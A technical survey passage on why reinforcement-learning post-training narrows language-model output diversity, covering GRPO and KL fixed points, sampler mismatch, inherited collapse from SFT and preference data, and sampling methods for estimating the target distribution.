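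Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied GRPO with an exact reverse-KL penalty and right-or-wrong rewards. Each round multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/(β·σ)), with σ taken from the previous round's policy. As the success rate rises, σ falls and the multiplier grows. Mroueh notes that a fixed point may not exist unless a small constant is added to the variance. By this formula, the running example has a fixed point below perfect accuracy only if β is above about 2.5. At ordinary values of β, the ratio of A to B stays at four to one while the policy approaches perfect accuracy, where σ is zero and the advantage is undefined.

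Moving K1 into the reward is therefore not a simple fix for GRPO. In their main experiments, Shah and colleagues tested it with an algorithm that does not divide by σ. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's normalised update increases 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p. They argue that adding a penalty to the reward before normalisation distorts that objective, and they report that runs that did this collapsed.

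This placement still keeps π* as a fixed point, because at π* the reward minus β·K1 is the same for every answer and so every advantage is zero. But π* is hard to reach. Near π*, the standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies the small differences that remain. Yao and colleagues instead add the penalty after the division and include the penalties on later tokens. Their method improved pass@16 in their main large-model experiment and kept entropy higher than penalties in the loss did.

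### Sampling from a truncated policy

The probabilities used to generate answers can also differ from those used to compute the gradient. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely next tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) uses the term "sampler mismatch" for runs where the learner still treats those tokens as draws from the full policy.

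Under exact sampling, adding the same constant c to every advantage changes nothing on average. With a different sampler, μ, it changes the logits by an average of

η·c·( μ − π )

Suppose the three answers in the running example are single tokens and the sampler keeps the top two. It then draws A 71% of the time, C 29% and B never. A positive c lowers B's logit, even though B is correct and was never sampled, while a negative c raises it. This drift stops only when μ and π agree. A positive c keeps moving the policy towards the sampler, which is a sharper copy of the policy, until the truncated tokens have almost no probability left.

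The sign law relates the sign of the constant to the change in entropy. A sampler is sharper than the policy if μ/π never falls as a token's probability rises, as with top-k, top-p and temperatures below 1. Wang and colleagues prove that, with such a sampler and small steps on a softmax policy, a positive constant lowers entropy and a negative one raises it. Samplers flatter than the policy, such as those with a temperature above 1, reverse both effects.

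Many GRPO implementations give every token equal weight, so long answers count for more. The constant that matters is therefore the average advantage per token, or net advantage, which can be nonzero even though the advantages of the answers in a group sum to zero.

The sign of the net advantage can depend on how the code treats answers that reach the length limit. For example, a group might contain a correct answer of 500 tokens, a wrong one of 500 and an unfinished one of 2,000. If the unfinished answer counts as a failure, the advantages are +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, and the net advantage, averaged over tokens, is −0.17. If the code masks the unfinished answer, so that it counts towards the group average but not the loss, the net advantage is +0.17. Under truncated sampling, counting the unfinished answer as a failure should therefore flatten the policy, and masking it should sharpen the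 policy.

Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-2B with right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. They sampled with top-k of 20 followed by top-p of 0.95, and about 30% of the model's answers reached the length limit. The table gives the change in entropy per step over 15 steps, in thousandths of a nat.

| Sampling | Over-length answers masked | Over-length answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated | −9.4 | +11.9 |
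| Exact | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Truncated, with the learner renormalised over the same tokens | +0.1 | −0.7 |

The difference between masking and failing almost disappears under exact sampling. It also disappears when the sampler still truncates but the learner uses the truncated probabilities, so the cause is the mismatch between the sampler's and learner's probabilities rather than truncation itself. At a temperature of 1.2, the directions reversed in all three seeds, as the sign law predicts. The signs were the same in OLMo-3-7B, but its entropy changed only about an eighth as much.

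In longer runs with failed answers, entropy rose from 0.30 to above 4 nats by step 50, and accuracy on held-out problems fell from about 46% to zero. With masked answers, entropy fell to 0.07 by step 100 while accuracy stayed near 65%. The 15-step control shows that mismatch caused nearly all of the early fall in entropy, though an observer of the masked run could easily blame reward maximisation or rich-get-richer dynamics. Wang and colleagues measured token entropy, not the number of solution methods, so it is unclear how many methods the masked run lost.

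A baseline that weights answers by length makes the net advantage zero, but in the 2B runs this only delayed the entropy explosion. Failed answers tend to pass through positions where the model is less confident and truncation removes more, so their negative advantages still have a larger effect. The resulting drift reinforces itself because a flatter policy loses more to truncation, which makes the next push stronger.

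The 9B experiment started from step 20 of an earlier run with uncorrected mismatch, when the model scored 78.7% on held-out problems. It counted over-length answers as failures and penalised long completed ones. After ten more steps:

| Training | Accuracy | Change in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated sampling, uncorrected | 75.3% | +0.215 |
| Truncated sampling, net advantage set to zero | 83.5% | +0.016 |
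| Truncated sampling, learner renormalised | 84.2% | +0.035 |
| Exact sampling, no other correction | 84.0% | +0.007 |
| Exact sampling, net advantage set to zero | 84.2% | +0.009 |

Setting the net advantage to zero added 8.2 points under truncated sampling and almost nothing under exact sampling. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may be recovery from damage done in the first 20 steps.

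Importance ratios, the usual correction for samples from another distribution, do not solve this problem because they can reweight the tokens that the sampler drew but not the ones it could never draw. In the 2B runs, they left 98% of the difference between masking and failing in place.

Renormalising the learner does solve the problem. For truncation, this is equivalent to score centering, which subtracts the average gradient under the sampler. The method comes from Marek and Ryabinin (2026), *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*. *Sampler Replay* (2026) proves that centering over the full vocabulary gives the same gradient as using the sampler's logits in the learner's forward pass. After renormalisation, the policy being trained is the truncated one, so that is the policy to compare with a target.

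Most runs probably don't have this problem. In a survey by Wang and colleagues, 7 of the 55 reports and recipes that disclosed their training sampler used a mismatched one without correcting for the mismatch. Another 50 did not disclose their sampler.

### Derive the fixed point first

A developer diagnosing a loss of diversity should derive the update's fixed point before checking whether the model reached it. The derivation starts from the average update as the code computes it, including the KL estimator and where it is placed, any division by σ, the weight on each token, the treatment of over-length answers and the sampler. Setting that update to zero gives the distribution to compare with the model. If the algebra is too hard, the developer can run the same update code on a toy policy with a handful of answers and see where it settles. If it never settles, there is no target to reach,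 and the loss of diversity depends on when the run stopped.

Suppose a GRPO run with β at 0.1 ends with 0.3% of its probability on an answer that scores 0.01 less than an alternative that is equally likely under the reference model. The implemented update converges to 0.25%, so the run has done almost exactly what its code specifies, and better optimisation would lower the answer's probability slightly further. Comparing the run with the textbook target, which gives the answer 47.5%, would wrongly suggest a severe failure of optimisation.

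## Diversity already missing from the reference model and the reward

A run can converge exactly to its target distribution and still give narrow answers, because the reference model and the reward can make the target itself narrow. If the reference model almost never uses method B and the reward only marks answers right or wrong, the target almost never uses method B either, whatever the value of β. A reward model that scores familiar-sounding text more highly narrows the target further.

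Collapse inherited this way comes from the objective, so a better optimiser won't bring B back. Raising β won't either, because it only moves the policy back toward a reference model that already lacks B.

### Which model to compare with

Researchers usually measure lost diversity against the base model, the one that pretraining produced. The KL penalty usually refers to a later checkpoint, the result of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. If N is the effective number of correct modes, the total loss splits into three parts:

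inherited loss = log N_base − log N_ref

loss from the reward and β = log N_ref − log N_target

loss from the optimiser = log N_target − log N_policy

Suppose the base model behind the running example split its correct answers evenly between A and B. SFT then moved the split to 80–20, and reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward moved it to 99–1. The effective number falls from 2 in the base model to 1.65 in the reference model, stays at 1.65 in the target, and ends at 1.06. On the log scale, 30% of the loss was already present in the reference model and 70% comes from the optimiser. Fixing the optimiser completely would therefore recover only that 70%.

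### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measured where the loss occurs in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, published in April 2026. They tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model family, all with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the other 12 belong to three lines:

- **Think** (three checkpoints) went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, came next, followed by reinforcement learning.
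- **Instruct** (three checkpoints) started from Think's SFT checkpoint. It had another round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without reasoning traces, and then its own DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** (six checkpoints) applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mix.

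The 15 tasks covered summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured their diversity in four ways: the variety of word sequences, the distance between sentence embeddings, how far answers imply or contradict one another, and the Vendi Score. The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

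| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Instruct row, the second round of SFT started from a checkpoint with 38% of the base model's diversity and raised that to 62%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT reduces a model's diversity regardless of the data.

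The four measures did not all change in the same direction. The average Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 effective answers to about 1.8. In story writing, however, the Think line's final model used more varied wording, with its variety of word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but told more similar stories, with embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

RL-Zero's 93% may overstate the benefit of reinforcement learning without SFT, because some of these runs may have kept the model's variety only by changing the model very little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right on 56% of attempts, the RL-Zero models on 49% to 61%, and the final Think model on 93%.

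Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. They report that this never restored diversity and conclude that the collapse is in the weights, not the reasoning format. Their mathematics results support this, but their summarisation results do not. On summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353. Some of that variety may come from bad summaries, since quality fell sharply on another summarisation task.

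All these figures are for the final answer, with any reasoning trace removed. A Think model could try several methods in its traces and write up each result in much the same way, so we can't tell from the mathematics scores whether it lost a method.

### Errors removed and correct answers lost

Training that only removes wrong answers also lowers overall diversity. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers by computing embedding distance over all 16 answers and again over only the correct ones. The share of the overall drop that remains among correct answers estimates how much of it is real narrowing.

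| Task | Share of the drop that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 83% |
| Three mathematics sets | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

Nearly all the diversity lost on HumanEval was among incorrect programs. But this result relies on embeddings designed for ordinary text, and the Think model's correct solutions were fairly uniform when compared by program structure.

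A problem counts toward a model's average only if the model solves it at least twice in 16 attempts, so the base model's average leaves out many problems that the trained models solve easily. The base model had about 1.7 effective answers on GSM8K, while the trained models converged to between 1.3 and 1.6 on most of the checkable tasks. But the Vendi Score also tends to rise with the number of answers, and on GSM8K the trained models had about 15 correct answers to the base model's 8.5. The real narrowing is probably larger than those scores suggest.

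Variety among correct answers is useful in practice. On a set of algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the final Think model without its reasoning both scored about 49%, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking a majority vote over 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

Much of this narrowing happened during SFT, so it is not evidence that the optimiser caused it. Narrowing would be such evidence in a run with right-or-wrong rewards and a KL penalty, which has a different target from SFT.

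### The data behind the reference model

SFT fits the model to the distribution that produced the example answers by minimising forward KL. If two related teachers wrote all of those answers, perfect SFT would reproduce the teachers' narrow range. Karouzos and colleagues explain the Think line's early collapse this way.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, provide the best evidence that SFT moves diversity towards that of its data. They measured collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, and used average similarity instead when exact matches were too rare to be useful. They trained four small models on people's answers to three social surveys. Three of the models started with median collision rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level, and with enough data all four came close to the human level.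 On programs written by people, the models started at between 0.74 and 1.64 times the human level and moved towards it from above and below.

They also prove that the model's collision probability differs from the data's by at most √KL(data‖model). The bound is useful for short answers, but for long ones the divergence can easily exceed 1. The bound is then trivial, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

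Researchers can trace some inherited habits to particular documents. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern featuring the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories. When asked to name a tree, they chose oak 95% of the time. On open checkpoints from three training pipelines, SFT moved answers the most towards those that other models give, and later stages changed little. Parikh notes that Liu, using a different measure, found that diversity within a single model fell most during preference optimisation. Two other studies that Parikh cites suggest that SFT amplifies a concentration already present in the base model. If so, some of the diversity missing from the reference model was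 already missing after pretraining.

The Olmo 3 comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from the data and how much from the training stage, because the two changed together. Nobody trained the base model directly on the Instruct data, or ran Think's DPO on a checkpoint whose outputs were still varied. Karouzos and colleagues therefore say that the location of the collapse "co-varies" with the data.

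The reinforcement learning stages of Think and Instruct also had no KL penalty. Without one, the objective had no unique optimal distribution when correct answers earned equal reward, and the SFT and DPO checkpoints affected the outcome only as starting points. In the Instruct line, the reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K.

DPO has a reference model and a target distribution of the usual form. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the 23-point drop in the Instruct line to the mode-seeking direction of the KL term. But the drop could also have come from preference data that defined a narrow target, and they did not compute the target to check.

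### What happens to a 60–40 preference

Preference data can produce a narrow target even when the reward model has learned people's preferences perfectly. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model gives almost no weight to a minority preference. The "algorithmic bias" they describe comes from the objective, since they assume in their proof that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the global maximum.

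RLHF usually fits rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer A to B at

p = 1 / ( 1 + exp( R(B) − R(A) ) )

The reward gap is therefore log( p/(1 − p) ). If 60% of people prefer A, the gap is log 1.5, or 0.405. Putting that into the pairwise formula gives

π*(A)/π*(B) = [ π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) ]·( p/(1 − p) )^(1/β)

The exponent 1/β causes the problem by magnifying the human preference. When β is 0.1, the exponent is 10, so human odds of 1.5 to one become about 58 to one. The table shows A's share of the target for three reference models.

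| β | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 80% | Reference gives A 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 86% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 90% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 99.6% | 93.5% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Only the top-left cell reproduces the human split, which requires both a β of 1 and an even-handed reference model. Even at a β of 1, a lopsided reference model can turn the majority answer into the minority one. Xiao and colleagues show that swapping the KL penalty for another divergence from the same family does not remove the bias. Stopping early can reduce it, but training is still moving towards the wrong distribution.

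*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same result and gives typical β values of 0.01 to 0.1. Its example is a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical methods and 40% use coordinates. If the reference model gives both approaches equal probability and β is 0.1, the target distribution uses coordinates 1.7% of the time. If only coordinates work, 16 attempts would include at least one solution using them 24% of the time, compared with over 99.9% for a model that kept the 60–40 split.

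Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for this loss of diversity, but the penalty seems to have the opposite effect. It counteracts the policy's tendency to always give the majority answer, but too weakly at ordinary strengths.

It isn't clear that a model should match the 60–40 split. The same reward gap of 0.405 would result if 60% of people firmly preferred A and 40% firmly preferred B, or if everyone found the two nearly equal and chose A slightly more often. In the first case the target drops the answer that a large minority prefers, and in the second it drops one that people like almost as much as A. Some of the disagreement may also be labelling noise, and Slocum and colleagues accept that favouring the majority can then help by averaging out mistakes.

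Xiao and colleagues looked for the extreme case in practice by drawing pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect differences in length are responsible, since every extra token lowers an answer's probability. If so, the result is mostly about individual strings and may not hold for whole groups of answers.

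### Rewards for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the preferences themselves favour conventional answers. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters reward this, the learned reward contains a bonus for text that the reference model already finds likely:

R(y) = R_true(y) + α·log π_ref(y)

Here α is the strength of the typicality bias. As with any reward that includes the reference model's log-likelihood, the exponent on π_ref in the target rises above 1:

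π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)·exp( R_true(y)/β )

Among answers of equal true quality, the target is therefore more concentrated than the reference model at every β, although raising β brings the exponent closer to 1. Skobelev and colleagues point out that collecting more labels doesn't help, because a larger sample of biased preferences only gives a more precise estimate of the same biased reward.

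To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. They measured typicality with two large base models. The estimated α was 0.57 with one and 0.65 with the other, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

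In four more preference datasets, tested with five smaller base models, the preferred answer was also the more typical one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. This is weaker evidence because these comparisons did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the labels in one dataset. The lowest figure is also within sampling error of 50%. Even the HelpSteer result is only a correlation, since typical text may be clearer or better organised in ways that a correctness rating does not measure.

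The estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in the exponent because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. For a 300-token answer, the matching α is about 0.002. With β at 0.1, the exponent is then 1.02, which barely changes the ratio between two strings. Using 0.57 would instead give an exponent of 6.7 and turn a four-to-one ratio into about 11,000 to one.

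The bias can still shift a lot of probability between groups of answers. An odds ratio of 1.42 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.35, and at a β of 0.1 that gap multiplies the target odds by 33. Suppose two kinds of joke are equally funny and equally common under the reference model, but one uses wording that is a standard deviation more typical per token. The target distribution would then give that kind 97% of the probability shared between the two.

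About 70% of the loss in poem diversity that Zhang and colleagues measured during the training of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, came before the preference stage. The diversity score fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. Zhang and colleagues conclude that typicality bias plays a central role in mode collapse. The fall after DPO is consistent with a typicality bonus, but it would also fit ordinary preference collapse or a poor optimiser.

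Their remedy is to ask for several answers with a probability for each. With that prompt, the same DPO checkpoint kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% when asked directly for a poem, so the weights evidently still hold the alternatives. But each prompt has its own target distribution, so diversity under this prompt doesn't show whether the narrow answers to the direct prompt came from that prompt's target or from the optimiser.

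## Measuring the target without training a model towards it

Because π* is the reference model's distribution reweighted by reward, we can study the target by sampling from that model and scoring its answers, with no training and therefore no reliance on the optimiser. This is easy and nearly exact when a checker marks answers right or wrong, but it can fail badly when rewards are graded and β is small, often making the target look collapsed when it may not be.

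### Keeping the correct answers

Under right-or-wrong rewards, the target has the same mix of correct answers as the reference model. A developer can sample that mix by drawing answers from the reference model and discarding those that fail the checker used in training. The remaining answers are an exact sample of the target's correct answers at every β. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the simplest case of rejection sampling. To sample the whole target, the developer would also keep each wrong answer with probability exp(−1/β), which is about one in 22,000 when β is 0.1.

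The developer then sorts the correct answers into modes, using the partition fixed in advance, and does the same with the trained model's correct answers. If the trained model has a lower effective number of modes than the filtered reference model, the optimiser caused the loss.

The number of samples needed depends on how often the reference model succeeds. Collecting 16 correct answers takes about 21 samples at a success rate of 75%, 800 at 2% and 16,000 at 0.1%. Problems that the reference model never solves have to be left out. A solution with faulty reasoning stays in if the checker passes it, because the target contains it too.

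This comparison is also valid when the code penalises forward KL by mistake, since the forward KL target keeps the same ratio between tied answers. When β is zero, there is no unique target, but comparison with the filtered reference model still shows how far the mix has drifted.

### Matching sample size and temperature

Small samples understate variety. Suppose two models both split their correct answers 80 to 20 between A and B, a true effective number of 1.65. Estimates from four correct answers average 1.48, and estimates from 16 average 1.61. A trained model that is right 16 times out of 16 would therefore look more varied than a reference model that is right four times out of 16. Averaging the estimate over random subsets of the larger sample, each the size of the smaller one, corrects for this difference.

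Temperature matters even more, because the π_ref in the formula is the full distribution at temperature 1, with no top-k or top-p truncation. If A, B and C are single tokens, sampling at temperature 0.5 squares their probabilities before rescaling, which turns the four-to-one ratio between A and B into sixteen to one. B's share of the correct answers drops from 20% to 6% without any training. Someone who sampled the reference model at temperature 1 and the trained model at 0.5 would wrongly attribute that drop to the optimiser. A developer who deploys at a lower temperature may also want to measure diversity there, but finding the cause of a loss requires sampling both models at temperature 1.

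### Estimating the distance to the target

The same reference samples also give the normalising constant Z, which is the reference model's average of exp(R/β). With right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of p,

Z = 1 − p + p·exp(1/β)

The divergence between the trained policy and the target is then

KL(π‖π*) = E[ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − R(y)/β ] + log Z

where the expectation runs over the policy's own answers. For the policy that always answers A, with β at 0.1, this is 0.51 − 10 + 9.71, or 0.22.

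Estimating the success rate p from N reference samples gives an error in log Z of about √((1 − p)/(N·p)). With 1,000 samples and a success rate of 75%, the error is 0.02 nats, which is small enough for us to detect the loss of B. At a success rate of 2%, it is 0.22 nats, as large as the effect we are trying to measure.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses β·log Z in training, as the best score any policy could achieve on a prompt. It estimates this from eight reference answers, and using more improved accuracy on MATH-500 only a little. Eight is far too few for a diagnosis. If the reference model is right 5% of the time, all eight answers are wrong in two thirds of cases, and the estimate of log Z is then zero, when the true value at β = 0.1 is 7. The paper also computes its estimate with β = 0.5, to smooth it, and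 then trains with β = 0.001. This is reasonable for training, but it gives the constant for a different target.

Since this divergence also counts lost wordings, it is simpler to measure lost methods by comparing the two models' mode shares directly.

### Importance weights for graded rewards

A learned reward model gives no clean line between answers to keep and answers to discard. Importance weighting keeps them all and counts some more than others. It takes four steps:

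1. Draw N answers from the reference model.
2. Score each one with the reward model.
3. Give answer i the weight w_i = exp(R_i/β) / Σ exp(R_j/β).
4. Add up the weights in each mode to estimate the mode's share of the target.

The usual check on the result is the effective sample size, 1/Σ w_i², which runs from N when the weights are equal down to 1 when a single answer has all the weight.

In the version of the running example where the reward model scores B at 0.6, suppose 100 answers from the reference model contain 60 As, 15 Bs and 25 Cs. With β at 0.1, the effective sample size is 61 and the estimated share for B is 0.5%, which is correct. The estimate uses 15 Bs, even though B is rare under the target, because B is common under the reference model.

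The opposite case is much worse. Suppose the reference model also gives a fourth answer, D, 0.1% of the time, and the reward model scores D at 2. D then has 97% of the target's probability. Nine times out of ten, a sample of 100 reference answers contains no D, yet the effective sample size is still about 61. So a low effective sample size shows that an estimate is bad, but some bad estimates have a high one. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) gives the same warning about reference models that rarely produce high-reward answers.

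### Why reweighting fails at low β

Suppose the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying that curve by exp(R/β) gives another bell curve of the same width, with a mean 1/β higher. The KL divergence of the target from the reference model is then 1/(2β²).

| β | Divergence from the reference model (nats) | Chance that a reference answer scores as high as the target's average | Effective sample size as a share of N, for very large N |
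|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 16% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 0.003% | 0.00001% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 8 × 10^−24 | 4 × 10^−44 |

At β = 0.1, a typical answer from the target scores ten standard deviations above the reference model's average, and no feasible number of samples from the reference model would include one like it.

The calculation instead returns a misleading estimate. If the best of 1,000 answers beats the runner-up by 0.3, it gets 20 times the runner-up's weight at β = 0.1. The estimated target then consists almost entirely of that answer, and its effective number of modes is close to 1 however many modes the real target has. A careless developer would then blame the objective for the diversity loss every time. An effective sample size near 1 should therefore count as inconclusive.

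The bell curve is an assumption. Faria and Smith found that a mixture of bell curves described the reward scores they looked at, but a real reward model's scores probably stop rising well before ten standard deviations, which would make the true divergence smaller. Right-or-wrong rewards avoid this problem because the target's divergence is at most −log p, where p is the reference model's chance of solving the problem. Even for a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts, that limit is only 6.9 nats.

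Best-of-n sampling, which picks the best of n answers, doesn't avoid the limit. Faria and Smith show that, under strong assumptions, it approximates a target whose β falls as n grows. With a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives a β of about 0.32 for the best of 1,024 answers, and reaching 0.1 would take about 10^23 answers.

At low β, a developer can still use the pairwise formula, which gives the odds between any two answers they already have, at any β. They can also estimate mode shares at β values where the effective sample size is large enough, say 2, 1 and 0.5, and check whether the shares concentrate in fewer modes as β falls. Extrapolating to lower β is risky because the samples may not yet include the best answers in each mode.

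### Sampling the target directly

Rejection sampling gives independent, exact samples. It draws an answer from the reference model and accepts it with probability exp((R − R_max)/β), where R_max is the highest possible reward. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the expected number of rejections as the maximum of exp(R/β), which omits the normalising constant Z. The expected number of draws is exp(R_max/β)/Z. In the original running example, where A and B both score 1, this is 1.3 draws per accepted answer, whereas omitting Z would give 22,000.

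Nobody knows R_max for a learned reward model, so practical versions set a cap and always accept answers that score above it. Those answers keep their reference proportions, however much their rewards differ, so a low cap makes the target look more varied than it is. Li and colleagues cut decoding time by about 70% by accepting or rejecting short segments of text instead of whole answers. But their method scores unfinished text against a moving threshold, so it doesn't sample exactly from the original target.

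Markov chain Monte Carlo improves one answer repeatedly instead of starting afresh each time. QAlign, the method that Faria and Smith propose, works like this:

1. Start with an answer y from the reference model.
2. Pick a position in y at random and let the reference model rewrite everything from there on, which gives y′.
3. Move to y′ with probability min{ 1, exp( (R(y′) − R(y))/β )·|y|/|y′| }, where |y| is the length of y, and otherwise stay at y.
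4. Repeat many times.

The reference probabilities and Z cancel, so the method needs only rewards and lengths. In the long run the chain visits answers in proportion to π*, but this can take many steps. A rewrite that starts near the end of a solution can't change its method, and one that starts near the beginning is likely to lose the high reward the chain has built up. If the rewrite's reward is 1 lower, the chain accepts it 14% of the time at β = 0.5, but once in 22,000 attempts at β = 0.1.

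Faria and Smith avoided this by choosing β to suit the sampler. They wanted the chain to accept about half its proposals, partly so that it wouldn't get stuck in one mode, and settled on β = 1 for one reward model and β = 0.5 for another. A developer diagnosing a finished run has to use that run's β.

When chains get stuck, a single long chain stays in the mode where it began and can make a varied target look collapsed. Many short chains from separate starting answers keep roughly the reference model's mix and can make a collapsed target look varied. One way to check is to start some chains from answers that use method A and others from answers that use method B. If the two sets don't end up with similar shares of each method, neither describes the target.

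Zhao and colleagues' version of sequential Monte Carlo extends K partial answers one token at a time and weights each by how promising it is. It then resamples, copying partial answers with high weights and dropping those with low ones. The weights come from a learned "twist" function, which estimates the average of exp(R/β) over the ways the reference model might finish a partial answer. Final weights based on the real reward correct for errors in this function, so the estimate of Z is right on average even if the twist function is poor, though the estimate may then be very noisy.

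If the twist function assigns too little value to the opening moves of method B, resampling removes B before any answer is finished. To reduce this risk, Zhao and colleagues train the function with a forward-KL loss, which penalises it for missing parts of the target. But *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) found that this function is difficult to learn when the target concentrates on outputs that the base model rarely produces, which is also when collapse is most likely. *ETS* (2026), which samples the optimal policy for masked language models, avoids learning the corresponding term by estimating it from samples during generation.

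Resampling also makes the finished answers depend on one another. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) ran 64 candidates at a time and found that only about 14 distinct ones typically survived a resampling step. After several steps, most of the final answers may share an opening, and so use the same method. Taking one answer from each of many separate runs therefore gives a better estimate of mode shares than taking 64 answers from one run.

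### Bounding the distance between policy and target

Zhao and colleagues also show how to put limits on log Z, and so on the divergence between a policy and its target. The simplest version uses the trained policy as the source of samples, with the weight

w(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / π(y)

The average of log w over the policy's answers is never above log Z, and the average over the target's answers is never below it. The two shortfalls are exactly the two KL divergences. For a policy that gives A 99% of the time and B 1%, with A and B both scoring 1 and β at 0.1:

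| Quantity | Value | Distance from log Z |
|---|---|---|
| Average of log w over the policy's answers | 9.53 | 0.18, the reverse KL |
| log Z | 9.71 | – |
| Average of log w over the target's answers | 10.14 | 0.43, the forward KL |

Averaging several weights before taking the logarithm tightens both bounds, and sequential Monte Carlo tightens them further.

The upper bound matters most when a policy has collapsed. If the policy always answers A, every weight is the same and the effective sample size is at its maximum. The lower bound is then 9.49, and anyone who mistook it for log Z would conclude that the policy matched its target exactly. Detecting the missing B requires a sample from outside the policy. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend the forward KL for detecting dropped modes in models trained with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm.

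Computing the upper bound requires at least one exact sample from the target. With right-or-wrong rewards, we can get as many as we need by filtering the reference model's samples. But when rewards are graded and β is low, we usually have no exact sample, so we can't compute the upper bound.

### Power sampling against GRPO

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), the best-known attempt to match reinforcement learning by sampling alone, used a different target that involves no reward. This target, the power distribution, raises the base model's probability for each whole answer to a power α and rescales the results to sum to 1. With α at 4, the paper's usual setting, an answer twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely.

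Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token separately. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing 60%. A plan nearly always leads to the same correct answer, while guesses are split between a right and a wrong one. At a temperature of 0.25 the model plans only 16.5% of the time, but under the power distribution with α = 4 it plans 55% of the time, because the most probable complete answer begins with a plan.

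Karan and Du build each answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding a block, they make ten attempts to rewrite the text from a random position, and accept or reject each attempt by a Markov chain rule like QAlign's, with the base model's probabilities in place of rewards. They compared this with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had trained on mathematics problems:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programs) |
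|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% |

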